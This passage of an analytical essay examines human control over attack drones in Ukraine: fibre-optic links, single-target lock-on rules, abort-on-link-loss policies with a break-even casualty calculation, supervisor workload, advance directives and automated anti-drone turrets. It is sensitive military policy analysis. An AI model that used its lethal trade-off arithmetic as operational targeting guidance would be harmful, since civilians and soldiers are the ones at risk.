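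Most Ukrainian units use fibre drones at ranges of 15 to 25 kilometres. An officer of the Azov brigade told Channel 24 that fibre drones are slower and have a shorter range than radio drones, and that the cable can snap. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that the price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre. The cable for a 30-kilometre flight can cost almost $1,000, and some manufacturers are returning to wireless links.

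Ukraine has bought fibre drones on a large scale. Its forces received 374,000 through the state procurement agency in 2025, and by April 2026 they had received more than 92 percent of that number for the new year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre drones make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. An army under heavy jamming can evidently keep pilots in control of most of a force's drones if it can get enough cable.

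A good link does not guarantee a lawful attack. Most short-range drones give their operators a live view, yet UN monitors found signs of widespread unlawful use in Ukraine, and some operators appeared to have attacked civilians on purpose, UN News (2025) reports. Short-range drones killed 111 civilians and wounded 710 in July 2026, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). A pilot who wants to hit a civilian car also has full control of the drone, so the cable helps only when the pilot is willing to call off an attack.

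### One target, chosen before lock-on

When a target is beyond the reach of a cable, or cable is scarce, an army can combine radio control with terminal guidance. The main safeguard is then a rule that the software may follow only a target that a person has individually selected. This ensures that someone had information about that target and can answer for the choice.

Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two naval weapons. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made before launching it. A mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound depends more on its own interpretation of its orders. A drone locked onto one truck is like the torpedo, while a drone told to find "military trucks" is more like the mine.

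Planning cannot replace this choice when a target, such as a truck, appears during a mission, because nobody at headquarters could have assessed it in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* to a Dutch proposal that would count commanders' planning as meaningful control.

The burden falls mainly on the crew, which has to stay within radio range until lock-on, as Ukrainian units already do. The rule needs to set a maximum lock-on distance and require software that aborts the attack if it loses track of the target and then detects a similar vehicle.

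### When the link fails

Someone has to decide before launch what a drone will do if it loses its link. It can abort, continue to the target the pilot chose, or seek another target. Seeking another target makes it an autonomous weapon, and the rule on individual targets already excludes that.

An abort rule keeps humans able to stop an attack, because the drone must break off if nobody can reach it to call the attack off. According to Deveraux, US weapons that need a change of mission and cannot reach an operator must destroy themselves or return to base. He notes that this burdens units with poor communications.

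To illustrate how large the burden might be, suppose 60 percent of drones lose their link near the target, and a unit wants 100 attacks to reach their targets.

- Under a continue rule, it launches 100 drones. All of them arrive, 60 without supervision.
- Under an abort rule, only 40 percent arrive, so it has to launch 250.

If one crew member dies per 1,000 launches, the unit can expect 0.1 deaths under the continue rule and 0.25 under the abort rule, a difference of 0.15. If each proper abort saves one civilian and all lives count equally, the abort rule is better when pilots would rightly have called off more than one in 400 of the 60 unsupervised attacks (0.15 / 60).

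The same result follows from a single drone. After one aborts, the unit needs 2.5 more launches on average before another arrives, and those launches cost 0.0025 crew deaths. In general:

*break-even share = crew deaths per launch ÷ (share of drones that keep their link × civilians saved per proper abort)*

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.25 percent |
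| 30 percent of drones lose their link | 0.14 percent |
| 90 percent lose it | 1 percent |
| One crew death per 10,000 launches | 0.025 percent |
| One crew death per 100 launches | 2.5 percent |
| Each proper abort saves three civilians | 0.08 percent |
| One infantry soldier also dies per 100 aborted drones | 2.75 percent |

The rate of link loss matters less than one might expect. When it doubles from 30 to 60 percent, the break-even share less than doubles, because more link loss also means more unsupervised attacks that could go wrong. The rate becomes important when nearly every drone loses its link.

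The assumed rate of one crew death per 1,000 launches is probably too high, and the result changes in proportion to it. Russia plans to make 3.5 million small attack drones in 2026, according to UA.News. Launching them all in a year would kill 3,500 crew members at the assumed death rate. The incomplete Ukrainian database described earlier recorded 1,853 Russian operators killed or wounded in almost four years, so it would have to be missing most of the deaths for that rate to be right.

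The risk to the infantry is much larger. Under the abort rule, 150 of the 250 drones abort. If one soldier who needs the strikes dies for every 100 aborted drones, those aborts add 1.5 infantry deaths, ten times the extra deaths among the crew.

#### How busy the place is

How often a pilot would have a reason to stop depends mainly on where the target is. Suppose the link fails at lock-on, 18 seconds before impact, and a civilian walks up to the target once every two hours on average. The chance that one arrives in those 18 seconds is 0.25 percent, which is the break-even share. On a track between trenches where someone appears every five hours, the chance is 0.1 percent, so continuing the attack would lead to fewer deaths. On a village street where someone appears every ten minutes, it is 3 percent, so aborting is much better.

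A unit can therefore set a different rule for each place. If 80 of the 100 attacks are on the track and 20 are in the village, aborting everywhere loses 0.15 soldiers' lives and saves about 0.41 civilians. Aborting only in the village loses 0.03 soldiers' lives and saves 0.36 civilians. The second policy saves more lives overall and needs 130 launches rather than 250.

These figures hold only if the pilot notices every civilian in time. If the picture were so shaky that pilots noticed only one civilian in ten, the figure for the village would fall from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, barely above the break-even share. An abort rule therefore helps little unless the pilot can see well enough to notice when it applies.

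If one soldier's life counted as much as two civilians' lives, the break-even share would rise to 0.5 percent, and aborting would still be better in the village. A shortage of drones could have a larger effect. A unit with only 100 drones gets 40 attacks under an abort rule, and how much it loses by aborting depends on what the other 60 would have achieved.

### Limits on target type, area and time

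Limits matter most when nobody can stop the weapon, because they make its effects more predictable. Deveraux proposes that staff complete a checklist before using an autonomous weapon. It would cover flight paths, the area of attack and how long the weapon may operate without human contact.

He also suggests that the Pentagon could bar such weapons from attacking people, or wheeled vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones. But he thinks the weapons would be much less useful if they could attack only unmistakable targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles. They would be considerably less useful against Russian troops on motorcycles and in cars.

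A time limit on the drone's search may have smaller drawbacks. If a civilian walks up to the eventual target every two hours on average, the chance that one has arrived since a person last checked is about 15 percent after 20 minutes, but less than 2 percent after two minutes. With a shorter limit, the drone misses whatever it would have found later. The launch crew can stay just as far away, although it may have to launch more often to find the same number of targets.

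Commanders can also restrict where a weapon is used and who is nearby. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, explains in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that an army might use an autonomous weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out during the operation. This is often practical at sea, as with the CAPTOR mine described earlier. In a town, keeping civilians out may require putting soldiers on the streets, which would expose them to the danger the weapon was supposed to protect them from.

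### How many weapons one person can supervise

Limiting the number of weapons per supervisor protects the time each supervisor has to make decisions. Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". *FleetScape* (2026), which describes an interface for supervising drones, explains that researchers estimate fan-out from how long a robot can work alone and how long each interaction takes. If each drone flies alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise about ten.

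That works only if the drones take turns. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex operations, reports that in field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person supervised 100 air and ground robots, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Managing robots is also easier than judging whether to attack what each one has found.

Sudden changes in the number of drones also cause difficulties. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drone swarms. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the viewers had to report its colour. Accuracy showed no clear pattern when the swarm grew by two or four drones between clips, but it fell when the swarm grew by eight. The participants were recruited online and did not have to choose targets, so the results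 are weak evidence about combat. They do suggest limiting how many drones a supervisor can take over at once, for example when a colleague is killed.

Hunt and colleagues think a universal limit on swarm size is impractical, because the manageable number depends on the task. A rule for attack drones could instead limit simultaneous attacks. One supervisor might watch five drones in flight but let only one at a time go past lock-on. Five attacks would then take at least 90 seconds instead of 18, and the supervisor would have 18 seconds for each instead of 3.6. The infantry would wait up to 72 seconds longer, and some targets would scatter after the first explosion.

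Hiring more supervisors would avoid the delay, and with a good communications link they could work far from the front. But armies short of people want fewer supervisors per weapon. The Institute for the Study of War reports that a source in Russia's defence industry claimed new software lets one operator switch between several drones in flight.

### Deciding in advance

An advance control directive is a set of instructions that commanders prepare and approve before a mission, for situations in which there will be no time to decide or no working communications link. Devitt adapts the method from medicine, and it depends on rehearsal. Commanders would work through very fast events in a slowed-down simulation and very slow ones in a sped-up simulation, so that they could think about each decision at human speed.

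For the strike on the army truck, a directive might cover the following cases:

- If the link fails before lock-on, abort.
- If it fails after lock-on and the truck is on an open road, continue for no more than 18 seconds.
- If the truck enters a village after the link has failed, abort.
- If the software detects a person on foot near the truck, abort.

A directive would give the commander hours to consider these cases. It would also make it clearer who is responsible, because investigators could later ask why the commander had approved them. A directive puts no crew in danger by itself, though the abort instructions have the drawbacks described above. The last instruction also depends on whether the software can tell a civilian from a soldier or a tree.

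Armies already use similar methods with human subordinates. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), mainly from the US Army's research laboratory, describe confirmation briefs, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, and back briefs, in which they explain in detail how they will carry it out. A drone cannot explain its plan in this way, but its operators and engineers could predict what it would do in a set of test cases, then run the cases to check their predictions.

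The ICRC's Defina thinks earlier decisions cannot replace human control during the attack. Deveraux would accept planning by trained and certified staff as sufficient human judgement to launch an autonomous weapon. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving a person able to adjust the plan at the last minute. That seems right while the communications link to that person works. After it fails, a directive prepared beforehand is better than a response improvised by software, but it covers only the situations included in the rehearsal.

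The proposal remains largely untested. Devitt offers a method for writing directives but does not settle which prohibitions and limits they should contain or whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to follow them.

### Training people to refuse

A supervisor with enough time can still approve whatever the software proposes. Deveraux wants a formal qualification for operators of autonomous weapons, modelled on the US Army's programme for soldiers who direct fire from other units. Those soldiers study the subject and then have to pass simulated missions. The operators' missions could include false targets, so that instructors can see who approves them.

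Interfaces can help by showing how old the picture is, what evidence the software has used and what it might have missed. They also have to limit what they show. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes an experimental reconnaissance system that plans routes for up to five drones from a single sentence, leaving the operator mainly to check the routes beforehand and the pictures afterwards. Even a successful search may return dozens of pictures, so the paper suggests ranking them and grouping similar ones. The study included no human operators, so it is still unknown whether they would catch the system's errors.

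Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against software that suddenly leaves a difficult decision to a person who has no time to understand it. The person may then take the blame for a fault in the design. An alarm that requires the pilot to confirm a target two seconds before impact would create this problem.

Each extra check takes a few seconds, and training keeps people away from their units for weeks. Operators can do most of the training in safety, so the risk to soldiers comes mainly from having fewer crews in the meantime. Armies may be tempted to save that time. The Russian industry source also claimed that AI would shorten operators' training by one to two months. Operators may need less training to fly a drone when software steers it, but the software does not make it easier to judge a target.

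### Robots for supplies and the wounded first

An army that wants to protect soldiers through automation can start by automating the trips that bring ammunition to the front and carry the wounded back, rather than attacks. Fibre-optic drones have made these trips especially dangerous. A Ukrainian medic who served in Kursk told the Atlantic Council that drones were watching every route and supplies could no longer get through.

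A supply robot that loses its link can stop, turn back or follow its planned route, none of which requires a decision to attack anyone. It can still run someone over, and a robot carrying a wounded soldier must not be allowed to destroy itself. These problems concern safe driving and medical care rather than control over the use of force.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that the number of tasks completed by ground robots almost doubled in September 2025, according to Mezha's *Ukrainian drones increased the destruction of Russian targets by 10.8%* (2025). The figure does not separate supply runs from evacuations or attacks, or show how many lives the robots saved.

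Supply robots can also make it less dangerous for crews to keep control over attacks. An abort rule requires more launches, so someone has to bring the crew extra drones. Robots could do this, and the main cost would be equipment. If they halved the crew's deaths per launch, the break-even share in the earlier calculation would fall from 0.25 to 0.125 percent, and aborting would then be the better rule in quieter places too.

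### A jammed link, a village and troops under fire

In some situations, every choice puts people at serious risk. Suppose enemy soldiers are firing at a platoon from a vehicle on a village street. A drone has locked onto the vehicle, but jamming has cut its link to the operator, and civilians may be trying to flee.

With one infantry death per 100 aborted drones, the break-even share is 2.75 percent. The share on the village street is 3 percent, so the calculation slightly favours aborting. With one death per 20 aborted drones, the break-even share rises to 12.75 percent, and continuing would save more lives on average. No commander under fire knows either rate well enough to choose between the rules this way, and people on that street may behave differently once the shooting starts. A favourable average also would not make a particular attack lawful, because the rule of proportionality still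 applies.

A fibre-optic drone would often be the best option. These drones can operate unhindered among thick-walled buildings in dense urban terrain, according to the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones*. But the crew may have none ready, or the vehicle may be out of range. Under a directive written the day before, the drone could abort in the village, which would protect the civilians but leave the platoon under fire. It could instead continue, but then nobody could stop it if a family ran into the street.

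### Too many attackers at once

Very large attacks overwhelm human supervision even when the links work. Russia launched almost 6,900 drones at Ukraine in September 2025, or about 230 a day, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine forms dedicated drone command as Russia fires 6,900 drones* (2025). If 100 drones reached one base within a minute and each needed ten seconds of human attention, the base would need 17 supervisors.

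Ukraine has fielded a gun turret that finds and tracks incoming drones and calculates their paths. The operator only has to press a button to authorise the shot, according to Forsal's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*. If 100 drones came in a minute, the operator would have to press it every 0.6 seconds, too fast to check anything. Letting the turret fire by itself would give up little real control, and the targets are machines.

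Strict limits on what the turret may fire at would make this fairly safe while only enemy drones are in the air. When friendly aircraft are there too, a mistake could destroy one of the base's own returning drones, or it could bring down a helicopter carrying wounded soldiers and kill people, as the Patriot crews' mistakes did. The commander can keep friendly aircraft out of the area, but then the wounded have to wait.

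The problem is worse if dozens of infantry on motorcycles follow the drones. The defenders again have only seconds for each target, but now the targets are people, and some may be trying to surrender. A turret that fires at everyone who approaches might save the base but also kill people who have stopped fighting. If a person had to choose each target, the defenders would need more gunners, and those gunners would have to be at the base if the enemy had jammed the links.
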